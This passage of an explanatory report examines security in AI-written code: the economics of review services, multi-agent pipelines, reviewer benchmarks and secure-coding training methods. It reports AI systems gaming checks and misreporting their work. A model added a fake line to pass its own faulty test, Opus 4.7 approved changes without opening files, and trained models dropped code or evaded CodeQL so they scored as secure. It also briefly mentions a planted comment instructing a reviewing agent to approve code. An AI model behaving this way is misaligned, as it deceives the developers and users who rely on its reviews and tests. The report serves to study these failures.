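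Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes a cheaper option, a plugin that checks Claude's edits for risky patterns at no charge. The plugin also has a model review the changes at the end of each turn and look more deeply at each commit, or saved set of changes. These model reviews cost extra. The plugin works on every plan, but somebody has to install it, and people who never think about security are probably the least likely to do so.

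Other companies charge a flat rate. CodeAnt AI, a rival of Anthropic's in code review, offers unlimited reviews for $24 per user per month, according to its employee Sood in *Anthropic Claude Code Review*. Suppose ten programmers each open three pull requests a week, or about 130 a month in total. CodeAnt would charge $240, while Anthropic's service, at $20 per review, would cost about $2,600. These prices don't show which service finds more flaws. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic describes its service as built for depth and more expensive than lighter tools.

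Any of these prices could soon be out of date. Codacy, which also sells code review, found in *AI code review · billing model comparison* (2026) that three of five vendors changed how they charge between April and June 2026.

### When skipping a review saves money

A developer who cares only about their own costs should pay for a review if

cost of review < p × d × L × s

where p is the chance that the change contains a vulnerability, d is the chance that the review finds it and someone fixes it, L is the average loss if the vulnerability reaches users, and s is the share of that loss the developer bears. L has to include the cases where no attacker ever notices the flaw and the loss is zero.

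Take some made-up but plausible figures. A review costs $5, 2% of changes contain a vulnerability, the review catches 70% of them, and each one that gets through causes an average loss of $10,000. The review then prevents an expected loss of

0.02 × 0.7 × $10,000 = $140

which is 28 times its cost. If the developer would bear the whole loss, paying for the review is an easy decision. If the developer would bear only 3%, the review is worth $4.20 to them, and skipping it saves them 80 cents on average. The same decision costs users and everyone else an expected $135.80.

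With these figures, the review pays for itself once the developer bears about 3.6% of the loss. If the review costs $20, about the average for Anthropic's Code Review, the threshold rises to 14%. The time a person spends reading the findings raises it further.

A developer's share of the damage from a leak can be small. When an application leaks medical records, its users can't get their privacy back, while the developer may only lose some customers or shut the application down. A bank stands to lose far more money and reputation. The inequality implies that small projects with sensitive data and little to lose will be among the worst protected. Rules that made developers pay for more of the damage would give them a reason to buy reviews, even if the price and the models stayed the same.

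A review is also worth less to a team that already uses a static analyser. In Snyk's test, Opus 5 found 12 vulnerabilities that the static analyser had missed, or 11% of the total. Using 0.11 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected benefit from $140 to $22. A $5 review still saves society more than it costs, but it now pays for itself for the developer only if the developer bears at least about 23% of the loss.

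People can also skip a review because they misjudge the risk. If a developer thinks that only 0.2% of changes are vulnerable when the true figure is 2%, a review worth $140 seems worth only $14, even to someone who would bear the whole loss. Perry and colleagues found overconfidence among people with an AI assistant, which suggests that this happens. Better information would help such a developer, but it wouldn't change the decision of one who knows the risk and expects other people to bear the loss.

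The inequality shows how a reasonable team could end up without a security review. It isn't evidence that most teams without one have done this calculation, and many may never have considered the question.

### Would a bigger budget be enough?

Someone who asks an agent for a small feature probably expects to wait a few minutes and pay a dollar or two. One possible explanation is that secure code takes more thought than that budget allows. If so, a tenfold budget would fix much of the problem, and agents that work longer should write more secure code.

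The LSCBench results don't fit that prediction. Wu and colleagues ran every model at its highest reasoning effort and allowed up to 500 turns, or steps, per task, so the budget was generous. Claude Fable 5 wrote secure code most often and took the fewest turns. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 took about twice as many turns and wrote secure code less often.

That comparison alone is weak, because a more capable model may need fewer steps and also make fewer security mistakes. Comparing attempts by the same model gives better evidence, and there secure attempts mostly took about as many turns as working but vulnerable ones. The exceptions were Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, whose secure attempts took markedly more turns when they had to rebuild a whole section of a project. The proper test would be to give the same model a small budget and then a large one, which Wu and colleagues didn't do.

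The agents also spent their extra turns on work other than finding vulnerabilities, because nobody had asked them to look for any. They could use the time for more functional checks, as Kimi K3 did with its 33 tests of the settings importer. A one-sentence security reminder, which costs almost nothing, helped three of the four models that received it far more than the extra turns did. This suggests that a lack of money is not the only reason the first draft is insecure.

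More money helps when it pays for a search, but the returns can fall quickly. In Snyk's test, Opus 5 found 81 vulnerabilities at medium effort for about $80, or roughly $1 each. At high effort it found four more for an extra $85, or about $21 each. Moving from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 at the same effort cost about four times as much and found 12 more. In Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 35 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna but was credited with 11 fewer vulnerabilities, partly because of the lines it pointed to. Tal and colleagues ran each of these once, so a second run could give somewhat different numbers.

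The software around the model can matter more than the amount spent. Lu and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro in three different agents. The unaided results on the same ten tasks were:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 | $8.58 |
| EnIGMA | 5 | $21.06 |
| Cybench | 5 | $49.34 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that EnIGMA and Cybench may have lost useful information by cutting off older parts of the session, forcing the model to work things out again. The cost-saving methods they tried were also unreliable. An agent solved the task both with and without the method, and spent less with it, in only 24% of the paired runs. Their own tool, which stores what the agent has learned about how input reaches risky code, cut costs by 18% for Codex and 24% for OpenCode on 20 tasks without lowering the success rate.

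A developer might choose to search for vulnerabilities if it cost less. In the example above, the review cost $5 and was worth $4.20 to the developer, so an 18% price cut would make it worthwhile.

### Do AI companies profit from the flaws?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell models that write code and services that find the vulnerabilities in it. Critics see a conflict of interest, much as if the maker of an operating system also sold the antivirus software for it. A company that earns money from finding flaws has less reason to stop its models from creating them.

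The pricing of these services gives the criticism some support. An Anthropic code review costs more when it has more possible problems to verify, and fixing a finding can mean another paid session with Claude Code. Demand for review also grows with the amount of AI-written code. When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it said that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content*.

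If Anthropic let Claude write insecure code to sell more scans, it could lose customers to a competitor whose model wrote more secure code, but only if those customers could see the difference. With security, they often can't. For example, Kimi K3's functional score on LSCBench didn't show that its code was the least secure.

Competition works better for scanners, because customers don't have to buy the review from the company that sold them the model. Snyk, Codacy and CodeAnt all offer alternatives. In July 2026, OpenAI released the source code of its Codex Security command-line tool but kept the scanner behind it restricted. *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes the release as partly a competitive move against Anthropic's Claude Security. Competition should lower the price of a review, but it does less to improve the code that needs reviewing.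 Independent scanner companies also benefit when AI writes insecure code.

Flat-rate pricing would change the incentive more directly. If a company sold code generation and unlimited reviews for one monthly fee, it would have to pay to find every flaw its model wrote, so more secure code would raise its profit. CodeAnt offers unlimited reviews at a flat price, but several companies that sell both reviews and code generation have moved toward charging by usage. Bugbot, the review tool from the makers of the code editor Cursor, is switching from $40 per user to usage-based charges, according to Codacy. GitHub has charged for Copilot's code reviews by tokens and computing time since June 2026, according to Codacy's *AI Code Review Cost Per Pull Request*.

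These arguments concern motive, and the test results show no sign that either company has held back its models' security to sell scans. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the two highest joint pass rates of the six models on LSCBench. OpenAI's gap on CWEval also narrowed more than any other family's, although most of that happened before Codex Security existed. It is harder to dismiss the milder criticism that a company with a limited research budget may put more of it into a scanner that customers pay for separately than into security checks that most of them will never notice.

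## What happens when a pipeline includes security work?

The code usually gets safer, but some vulnerabilities remain. In one experiment with GPT-4o, adding planning, security advice and review to the pipeline cut the share of programs that worked but were insecure from 30% to 9%. Review alone can miss many vulnerabilities. When two Airbnb employees tested three models on the code changes that had introduced past vulnerabilities at the company, the models found between 17.5% and 52.5% of the vulnerabilities.

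### Ten Linux programs rewritten from their manuals

At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, tried a pipeline with a lot of security work in it. They had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, write new versions of ten standard Linux programs in C, including the file viewer `less`, the build tool `make` and the file-transfer program `tnftp`. The agents worked from the public manuals and couldn't read or run the originals, although the model may have seen their code in training. The pipeline had five stages:

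1. An agent turns the manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests.
2. An agent designs the program, and another agent criticises the design until it has no more objections.
3. Agents write the code one feature at a time, following written rules for secure C, and run the tests as they go.
4. A fresh agent checks the finished program against the manual and the checklist.
5. Another fresh agent looks for vulnerabilities, with the help of static analysers and tools that detect memory errors while a program runs.

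If the last stage turned up a serious problem, the code went back for repair and then through both audits again, with a limit of 20 security audits.

The researchers then compared the new programs with the latest human-written versions by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random or altered input to see whether it crashes or hangs. The human-written programs had 15 distinct crashes and 4 hangs. The AI-written ones had 2 crashes and 3 hangs, and none had more failures than its human-written counterpart. Both crashes and one hang came from faults in older libraries that the human-written versions also use.

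By Shafique and colleagues' own counts, hangs were no more common in the AI-written code than in the human-written code, though they made up a larger share of the AI-written code's failures. Their paper nonetheless says that the AI-written code was more likely to hang. One hang did come from a poor choice by the agents. Their version of `ptx`, which indexes the words in a text, did work that grew with the square of the file's size, so it took over ten minutes on a 2.6 MB file without line breaks.

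Some of the AI-written programs avoided crashes through a different design rather than extra checks. The human-written `less` could read past the end of a table of screen rows, and the AI-written version has no such table. The AI-written `tnftp` does less than the original. It ignores accented letters typed at its prompt, so it happens to avoid triggering a bug in a library.

Fuzzing of this kind detects only crashes and hangs. The greeting page without an escape call would pass no matter how long it was fuzzed, because it runs normally even when the visitor's name is a script. The security audit of `tnftp` found a similar flaw, which let a malicious server send control codes that the user's terminal would execute without causing a crash. The results are therefore good evidence about memory errors but weak evidence about injection or access control. The ten programs also had detailed manuals,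 which most people who ask an agent for an application don't provide.

It's also unclear how much the security audit contributed, because Shafique and colleagues never ran the pipeline without it. The audit probably helped. In the command shell `dash`, it found an infinite loop that certain inputs containing a null byte could trigger, and the fuzzing inputs included null bytes. In `less`, it found more than 200 uses of memory that the program had never filled. But the written rules for secure C, or a strong model, may explain much of the result.

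The audits were slow and still missed a lot. `make` went through 14 security audits. It also passed all the agents' tests and more than 20 rounds of checking against the manual while it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers found this by trying to build real software with it, including the Linux kernel, and fixing it took about another week.

### Removing one stage at a time

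In *MACGEN*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what each stage of their pipeline adds, using CWEval's short tasks. The pipeline has a planner, a security advisor, a coder and a reviewer. The advisor reads the task, the plan and a first draft, identifies likely weaknesses and writes advice for that program. The reviewer checks function and security separately and can send the code back up to twice. The table shows their GPT-4o results with different roles switched on and off. The gaps are calculated from their figures.

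| Roles besides the coder | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 50.4% | 30.3 |
| Reviewer | 80.7% | 62.2% | 18.5 |
| Security advisor | 73.9% | 66.4% | 7.6 |
| Planner and reviewer | 84.9% | 65.5% | 19.3 |
| Planner and security advisor | 79.0% | 68.1% | 10.9 |
| Planner, security advisor and reviewer | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 |

The security advisor closed more of the gap than any other role, but with the advisor alone, fewer programs worked. Adding the planner recovered most of that loss. Adding the advisor to a pipeline that already had a planner and a reviewer raised the joint pass rate by only five percentage points, or six of the 119 tasks, probably because the reviewer was already catching some of the same flaws. Each setup wrote one program per task, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

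The pipeline improved security less when newer models wrote complete server applications for BaxBench. The share of Claude Sonnet 5's applications that passed both functional and security tests rose from 42% to 61%, but most of this gain came from getting more applications to work. The share that passed functional tests rose from 58% to 79%, while the share of working applications that failed security tests fell only from 27% to 23%. GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern.

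The extra stages were cheap on short tasks. At GPT-4o's prices, the whole pipeline cost $0.91 for 25 Python tasks, or about four cents each, and each task took about 28 seconds. An earlier method called INDICT, in which two critic agents discuss the code, cost five times as much and scored lower.

The advisor also skips its analysis if a task seems to carry no security risk, which avoids some of the harm that security reminders do to ordinary programming. It skipped all 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of general programming exercises, with GPT-4o, but only 114 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

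### Tests that the model writes for itself

A pipeline can also have the model write security tests. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) describe SecGent, a system that does this. It first picks the five CWE entries that best fit the task. A testing agent then writes one functional and one security test before any code exists, and a coding agent writes the program without seeing them. If a test fails, the coding agent receives the error and can try up to two repairs. SecGent keeps a repair only if it passes a test that the old version failed and still passes every test that the old version passed.

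On CWEval, the full pipeline raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's joint pass rate from 81.2% to 92.1%. With the CWE entries but without the tests and repairs, the rate was 89.4%, so the entries account for about three quarters of the gain. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that naming the relevant weakness is often enough. The pipeline makes at most nine model calls per program, four of them to choose the CWE entries.

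A general reminder to write secure code helped the same model much less. Al Mamun and Uddin ran Sonnet 5.5 on 48 of the tasks in Claude Code, where it could test its own work. The reminder raised the joint pass rate only from 86.7% to 87.9%, because the functional pass rate fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. SecGent's joint pass rate on those tasks was 93.3%.

The self-written tests helped mostly by leading to repairs of programs that didn't work. SecGent kept 291 repairs across five models. Of these, 71 turned a failing program into one that passed both of CWEval's own tests, and 66 of those 71 programs hadn't worked before the repair. Another 11 repairs made a program that had passed both tests fail at least one.

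In one of those 11 cases, the program correctly listed the contents of a folder, but the model's own test wrongly expected the folder's name to appear in the list. To fix the failure, the model added a made-up line containing that name, so the program passed the faulty test but no longer listed the contents correctly.

### When revision makes code less secure

These pipelines all revise code repeatedly, which can make it less secure. Shafique and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Shukla and colleagues in which a model repeatedly rewrote mostly very short programs. The programs tended to become less secure, and prompts that focused on security didn't prevent this.

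*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a similar problem in 96 chains of revisions by GPT-4o. The degradation rate was 28.6% even when the prompts explicitly asked for more secure code. The paper attributes this to each revision having several aims at once, such as speed, readability and new features. If security depends only on a sentence in the prompt, a revision meant to improve something else can remove a check. For example, the model could remove the escape call when asked for a shorter greeting page.

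GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of these experiments with a leading 2026 model. The closest evidence comes from pipelines that check each revision. In the Wisconsin study, Claude Opus 4.8's security fixes sometimes introduced new faults, but repeated audits caught many of them and the finished programs performed well. SecGent kept 52 of Sonnet 5.5's repairs based on its own tests. By CWEval's tests, 16 of those repairs turned a broken or insecure program into one that was both working and secure, and one did the reverse.

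Revision is plausibly safer when a test or a separate audit decides whether to keep each change. But Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 4.8 are also much better models than GPT-4o, and no experiment has separated the effect of these checks from the effect of using a better model.

One round of repair can also leave copies of the same mistake behind. In `less`, one audit led to a fix for a leak in how the program handled open files. The next audit found the same leak in three other places, and a later one found it in a fifth. Shafique and colleagues suggest that an audit that finds a flaw should search for similar code before moving on.

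### Whose job is security?

When several people could deal with a problem, each may leave it to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar effect in teams of Claude agents working on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less than agents working alone and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help.

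Naming a single agent as safety lead did help, as did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the whole team. The study tested only Claude models and looked at safe behavior in general, without counting vulnerabilities in code. So it's only a guess, though a reasonable one, that a security lead would reduce the number of missing checks.

Yu and colleagues tried a version of their coding pipeline in which every agent received the full notes of the agents before it, instead of only their finished work. With GPT-4o-mini on CWEval, the joint pass rate was 20 points lower. They suggest that the roles blur when agents read each other's reasoning. In their example, a critic that was supposed to check whether the code worked read a security critic's comments and began to comment on security too. Neither critic pointed out that the program failed whenever its output file didn't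 exist yet.

### How many real flaws do review agents find?

Most tests of AI reviewers use public or planted vulnerabilities, as Snyk's VulnBench does. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) instead used vulnerabilities that outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's own engineers had found in the company's code. In one test, an agent reviewed the change that had introduced the vulnerability. In the other, it searched the code as it stood just before the fix, starting from a list of files. The agents weren't told whether the code contained a vulnerability.

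| Model | Found when reviewing the change | Found when searching the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 30 of 49 (61%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 35 of 49 (71%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 18 of 49 (37%) |

With so few vulnerabilities, several of the differences between models could be due to chance. The two clearest are GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on changes and Sonnet 4.6's lead over Opus 4.7 when searching the code. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each finding, including its own, matched the known flaw. The test didn't measure false alarms.

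Opus 4.7 did badly at reviewing changes partly because it barely investigated them. In 12 of the 40 cases, it opened no files and reported that nothing was wrong. Most of these were small changes, such as a single altered setting, which can easily create a hole in access control. The instructions may have contributed, since they told the agents to accept missing a theoretical problem rather than raise a false alarm. When the task was to search the code, Opus 4.7 made nearly three times as many tool calls as it did when reviewing changes.

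Sonnet 4.6 sometimes noticed strange code without recognising the danger. In one case, it described a way around an authorisation check as an unconventional coding approach. GPT-5.5 read the same code and concluded that it let anyone carry out a privileged operation without logging in.

GPT-5.5 missed a different kind of flaw. In three cases, it read a file that loaded YAML in the same unsafe way as Kimi K3's settings importer, and it reported nothing. Sonnet 4.6 reliably flagged this mistake. A team that had Kimi K3 write the importer and GPT-5.5 do the security review could easily have shipped the flaw.

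All three models consistently missed certain kinds of flaw. They missed outside libraries with known vulnerabilities, which an agent can't recognise without an up-to-date list, and fields the company considers confidential, which can't be identified from the code. They also missed errors in business rules and attacks that pass through several services before doing harm.

### Making the secure version the easy one

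A library can prevent some mistakes before any reviewer looks at the code. For example, Python's library for signed login tokens requires a list of accepted algorithms:

```python
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])
```

Without the list, even an honest user can't log in. That is why Santos de Moura and colleagues found this flaw in only 4% of the working Python programs, compared with 73% of the Go programs. An attacker would still need the secret key to forge a token for most of the Go programs, so the flaw is less serious than skipping the signature check.

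YAML loading shows the same effect with the languages reversed. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, none of the working programs were vulnerable. In Python, 80% were, largely because the task's starting code imported an unsafe loader and the models used it. The other 20% called `yaml.safe_load` instead. Morkonda and colleagues had found no unsafe YAML loading in Python code from older tools, so the models probably knew how to load YAML safely. CWEval has only a few tasks for each of these weaknesses, so the percentages could be quite different on other tasks.

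Companies can apply the same idea to whole applications. Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The VibeSec Reckoning*, recommend starting from templates in which file storage is already private and login is set up. An AI tool had advised their team at the consultancy Thoughtworks to make a storage folder public. When the team objected, the tool answered that every company does this, and it offered a secure alternative only after they firmly refused.

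Koul and colleagues also recommend automatic checks that block a release, since a model may not follow a written rule. They describe their own experience and didn't measure how many vulnerabilities the templates prevented. But a secure default has an advantage over a review because it takes no extra work each time and protects people who never think about security.

### Can agents replace human reviewers?

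Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that AI agents can replace human reviewers for most changes. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their time reviewing code, and most of their comments concern style and small improvements rather than deep errors. When an agent has written hundreds of plausible lines, a person tends to approve them because they look right and the tests pass. As agents write more code, the review queue grows and each change gets less attention. Monperrus would therefore have independent agents review routine changes and people review risky or legally sensitive ones.

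An obvious objection is that a model may overlook the same flaws it tends to write. Monperrus accepts this and suggests leaving the security review to models that specialise in security. Because any single reviewer can miss a flaw, Monperrus also suggests having several different models review each change and approving it only if all of them agree. Airbnb's results give a rough idea of how much this could help. GPT-5.5 missed 47.5% of the flaws in changes and Sonnet 4.6 missed 67.5%. If their misses were independent, the chance that at least one of them would find a given flaw would be

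1 − 0.475 × 0.675 = 0.68

or 68%. The real figure could be lower, because the models shared some blind spots. A reviewing agent also has a weakness that people don't, which Monperrus acknowledges. An attacker can submit code with a comment that tells the agent to approve it.

In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) objects to relying on AI checkers at all. The most valuable vulnerabilities often depend on a rare combination of conditions, and a large program has too many possible paths to check them all, so a checker that finds nothing may not have reached the right path. An attacker can concentrate on one program for as long as they like and try again next year with a better model.

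This is a strong argument against treating a clean review as proof of safety, but it also applies to people, who have even less time to explore every path. Monperrus could be right that agents are no worse than hurried human reviewers, even if Livshits is right that neither makes a program safe.

The Airbnb study can't show whether people or agents are better reviewers, because it includes only vulnerabilities that had got past the company's checks at the time. Adding Opus 4.7's review to those checks would have been an improvement, even though it found only 17.5% of the vulnerabilities. Replacing human reviewers is riskier, because they may be catching other flaws that the agents would miss. Testing this would require giving people and agents the same changes, including ones whose flaws human reviewers had caught.

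Livshits would rather enforce security rules while the model is writing, so that it can't produce a page that inserts unescaped text or a program that reads from a list without checking its length. This could work well for mistakes that always have the same fix, but it wouldn't determine whether support staff may see a customer's orders. Even in the Wisconsin pipeline, where agents did most of the auditing and repair on their own, a person had to decide what the program should do when the manual was unclear.

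## Can models be taught secure coding by example?

Training on examples of secure code helps somewhat. After training on about 1,300 worked examples, the open-weight model QwQ 32B wrote working, secure code in 62% of its attempts on CWEval, up from 48%. On BaxBench, which tests complete server applications, the figure rose only from 18% to 22%. Earlier methods were reported to improve security much more, but a re-evaluation found that many of the programs counted as secure no longer worked.

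### Learning from repaired programs

Developers have fixed many vulnerabilities in public code, and each fix gives researchers a pair of programs that differ in little except security. For *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), He and Vechev collected about 1,600 programs from such pairs. In one pair, the fix is a single call to an escape function, which the greeting page also needs.

Their method, SVEN, trains a prefix and leaves the model unchanged. The prefix is a short series of numbers that goes into the model ahead of the request, and it is about 0.1% of the model's size. This prefix raised the share of secure programs from CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, from 59% to 92%. He and Vechev trained a second prefix to produce insecure code, and it lowered the share to 37%. Since such a small addition can push the model either way, CodeGen could probably already write both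 secure and insecure code.

In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) added this kind of lesson to instruction tuning. To find more pairs for their method, SafeCoder, they searched 145 million commits on GitHub. They kept a commit only if CodeQL found a vulnerability before the change and none after it. Cleaning and rebalancing left 465 examples, which they combined with SVEN's. They told GPT-4 to write a task description for each new pair and not to mention security, so that the model being trained would learn to write the secure version without being asked.

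Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For each security example, SafeCoder's loss is

− Σ mₜ · log P(sₜ) − Σ nₜ · log(1 − P(vₜ))

Here sₜ and vₜ are the tokens at position t in the secure and vulnerable programs. P is the probability the model gives a token after reading the task and the earlier part of the same program. The masks mₜ and nₜ are 1 for tokens that differ between the two programs and 0 for the others. The first sum gets smaller as the fix becomes more likely, and the second gets smaller as the flaw becomes less likely.

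In one of the pairs, the vulnerable program creates a 1,024-bit encryption key, which is too short to be safe, and the secure one creates a 2,048-bit key. Suppose each number is one token, and the model gives 1,024 a probability of 70% and 2,048 a probability of 30%. The loss is then −log 0.3 − log(1 − 0.7), or about 2.4. If training moves the probabilities to 5% and 95%, the loss falls to about 0.1. The rest of the program doesn't affect the loss because its tokens are the same in both versions.

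SafeCoder mixes these examples with ordinary ones, such as general coding requests with good answers, to keep the model useful while it learns about security. For the ordinary examples, it uses the standard loss, −Σ log P(oₜ), over every token oₜ of the answer.

With the full method, 92% of the programs from StarCoder-1B, a small code model, were secure, compared with 80% without the masks and 87% without the penalty on flawed tokens. Across six models, SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs from 59–70% to about 90%. Scores on HumanEval's general programming exercises fell by only 0.9 to 2.7 points, and He, Vero and colleagues called the result "security-for-free".

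However, SafeCoder hardly helped with weaknesses that weren't in the training data. On those, Mistral 7B improved by about ten points, but the other three models tested changed by between −4 and +1. SafeCoder seems mostly to have taught particular fixes, so it would need examples of every weakness that matters.

### Made-up tasks

Real fixes are scarce, so Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *PROSEC*, used models to generate the training data. In their method, ProSec, a general-purpose model combines an ordinary task with a CWE type to produce a task where that weakness is likely. For example, it turned a request for a program that finds the first non-repeating character in some text into a request for a web application that also displays the text on a page, where an attacker could insert a script.

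The model in training then attempts the task. If a static analyser finds a flaw in the code, the model receives a description of the flaw and tries to repair it. The vulnerable and repaired programs form a preference pair, and training makes the repaired program more likely relative to the vulnerable one. The model can often repair a flaw it has just written, which is another sign that it has security knowledge it doesn't use.

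A model trained only on these pairs might start to escape text everywhere, even in a program that just prints to a screen. ProSec therefore adds pairs for ordinary tasks, in which the plain program is preferred over the one with the security fix.

ProSec lowered the share of vulnerable programs from 51% to 33% for Phi-3-mini and from 52% to 26% for CodeLlama 7B. Training the same models on SafeCoder's data lowered it only to 45% and 40%, respectively. General coding scores rose slightly.

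A security score can be misleading by itself, as one of Xu, Su and colleagues' control experiments shows. When they trained a model with only a tenth of the ordinary pairs, its vulnerability rate fell to 6%, far lower than with the full method. But the model solved only 15% of general coding tasks, down from about 43% before training.

### Secure programs that didn't work

The SVEN, SafeCoder and ProSec papers all measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another. A model could therefore write useless programs for the security tasks without lowering its score. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) checked the same programs for both security and functionality. It tested SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that don't retrain the model: CodeGuard+, which steers the choice of each token, and PromSec, which repeatedly rewrites the request. The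 final version, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026), appeared at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference.

On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, every method except CodeGuard+ mostly lowered the joint pass rate. CodeGuard+ improved some models, but Dai and colleagues helped it by specifying which types of flaw the unaided model had produced. On a second set of 1,201 security-related tasks, almost no method improved the joint pass rate, and in some cases performance fell by more than half.

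To find out why, Dai and colleagues read programs by one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, that had gone from working but vulnerable to secure but broken. In about three quarters of the 69 cases from SVEN, the model had left out the vulnerable code, and a few others were junk, such as the word "task" repeated. In 12 of the 20 cases from SafeCoder, the code was missing, and in five the program still had a vulnerability that the static analysers had failed to detect. One program written with CodeGuard+ contained only import lines and the first line of a function, so it couldn't be exploited but was also useless.

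SafeCoder's loss function may explain this. Its second sum penalises the flawed tokens, which the model can avoid equally well by leaving the line out or by repairing it. The first sum is meant to teach the repair, but can do so only for situations like those in the training data. Dai and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They also found that CodeQL, which SVEN and SafeCoder had relied on, rated nearly all the code as secure, whether or not the model had any security training. In a sample they checked by hand, 21 programs were vulnerable and 21 were safe. CodeQL detected two of the vulnerable programs, and two other static analysers detected three and nine. This is a particular problem for SafeCoder, which used CodeQL both to select its training pairs and to grade its results. Some of its improvement may have come from learning to write code that CodeQL doesn't flag. Using a language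 model as the judge didn't solve the problem, since Llama 3.3 70B labelled every program in the sample vulnerable.

The re-evaluation is strong evidence against "security-for-free", but it doesn't show that examples can't teach security. He, Vero and colleagues designed SafeCoder for use during instruction tuning and said it didn't cover models that had already been through it. Most of the models in the re-evaluation could already follow instructions, so SafeCoder might do better when used as intended. The second set of tasks was also so hard that GPT-4o passed all the functional tests on only 9% of them, which left little room for any method to show an improvement. Dai and colleagues didn't test ProSec, so it's unknown whether its gains would remain under the same check.

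### Teaching the reasoning

SecPI, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, teaches a model to think about what could go wrong before it writes code. To build the training data, they took about 49,000 ordinary coding tasks from a public collection and used a small OpenAI model to pick out those where a plausible solution could contain a vulnerability. That left 1,327 tasks, all in Python and most of them easy.

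Wang and colleagues then had a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, act as the teacher and solve each task. In a detailed prompt, they instructed it to identify the CWE types that might apply, write code that works, and then make sure the code contains none of those weaknesses. Finally, they trained the student model on the original tasks paired with the teacher's reasoning and code, leaving out the detailed prompt. The whole process cost less than $100 for a model with 32 billion parameters.

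Removing the prompt is what makes the behavior a default. If r is the teacher's reasoning and s its solution, training makes this loss smaller:

−log P(r, s | task)

With the prompt removed from the training examples, nothing in the requests indicates that security matters, so the student can make the teacher's answers more likely only by becoming more likely to reason about security on ordinary requests. If the prompt had stayed, the student could have learned to look for weaknesses only when the prompt was present.

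After training, the share of QwQ 32B's reasoning texts on CWEval that contained any security-related word rose from 46% to 100%, and the share that mentioned the specific weakness rose from 15% to 52%. On the greeting task, the trained model first worked out how much memory the message needed. It then went back over the request, identified that the message would appear on a web page, named CWE-79 and escaped the visitor's name. In another example, it wrote a logging service that rejects messages with line breaks, which prevents the log injection that most models still allow.

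### What SecPI changed

Wang and colleagues trained four open-weight reasoning models. The "D" in three of the names means the model originally learned to reason from a larger model's output. The table shows their results before and after SecPI, without any security reminder. The functional pass rates and conditional vulnerability rates are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | CWEval: joint pass rate | CWEval: functional pass rate | CWEval: conditional vulnerability rate | BaxBench: joint pass rate | LiveCodeBench: problems solved |
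|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% → 62.2% | 84% → 71% | 42.5% → 12.5% | 18.4% → 22.0% | 59.4% → 52.6% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% → 54.1% | 74% → 63% | 36.6% → 14.8% | 15.7% → 17.3% | 53.2% → 55.3% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% → 37.1% | 55% → 49% | 46.3% → 24.6% | 7.3% → 9.3% | 52.0% → 45.0% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% → 49.2% | 67% → 62% | 39.1% → 20.2% | 8.1% → 10.1% | 53.8% → 55.3% |

Unlike the older methods in the re-evaluation, SecPI raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure, and it did so for every model on both benchmarks. A model can't raise that share by writing empty functions. For comparison, PurpCode, a model that learned secure coding partly through rewards, reached 30.9% on CWEval.

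But SecPI has a milder form of the same problem. All four models wrote fewer working programs on CWEval after training. QwQ 32B's gap between functionality and security narrowed from about 36 points to 9, but nearly half of that improvement came from the model writing fewer working programs. Someone who uses any program that works is still much better off, because the share of working programs that were vulnerable fell by 30 points.

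The gains on BaxBench are small largely because these models struggle to write a working server. Wang and colleagues first had to train them on the benchmark's format to get measurable results. Even then, only about 29% of QwQ 32B's applications worked, so perfect security would have raised the share that were both working and secure from 18.4% to 29% at most. Among the applications that worked, the share with vulnerabilities fell from 36% to 16%.

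After training, two models scored about seven points lower on LiveCodeBench's programming puzzles and two others scored about two points higher, though some of this could be chance. Wang and colleagues argue that training preserves general ability better than a reminder does, because reminders lowered the scores of o3 and o4-mini. Their results for QwQ 32B don't support this, since it solved 59.4% of the problems with SecPI's detailed prompt, the same as with no prompt, but only 52.6% after training.

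On CWEval, the detailed prompt also did nearly as well as training, giving the untrained QwQ 32B a joint pass rate of 60.7%. On BaxBench it didn't help at all. A company that controls every request to its model could therefore get much of the benefit on short tasks by adding the prompt itself. But training also protects people who would never think to add one.

### Habit or knowledge?

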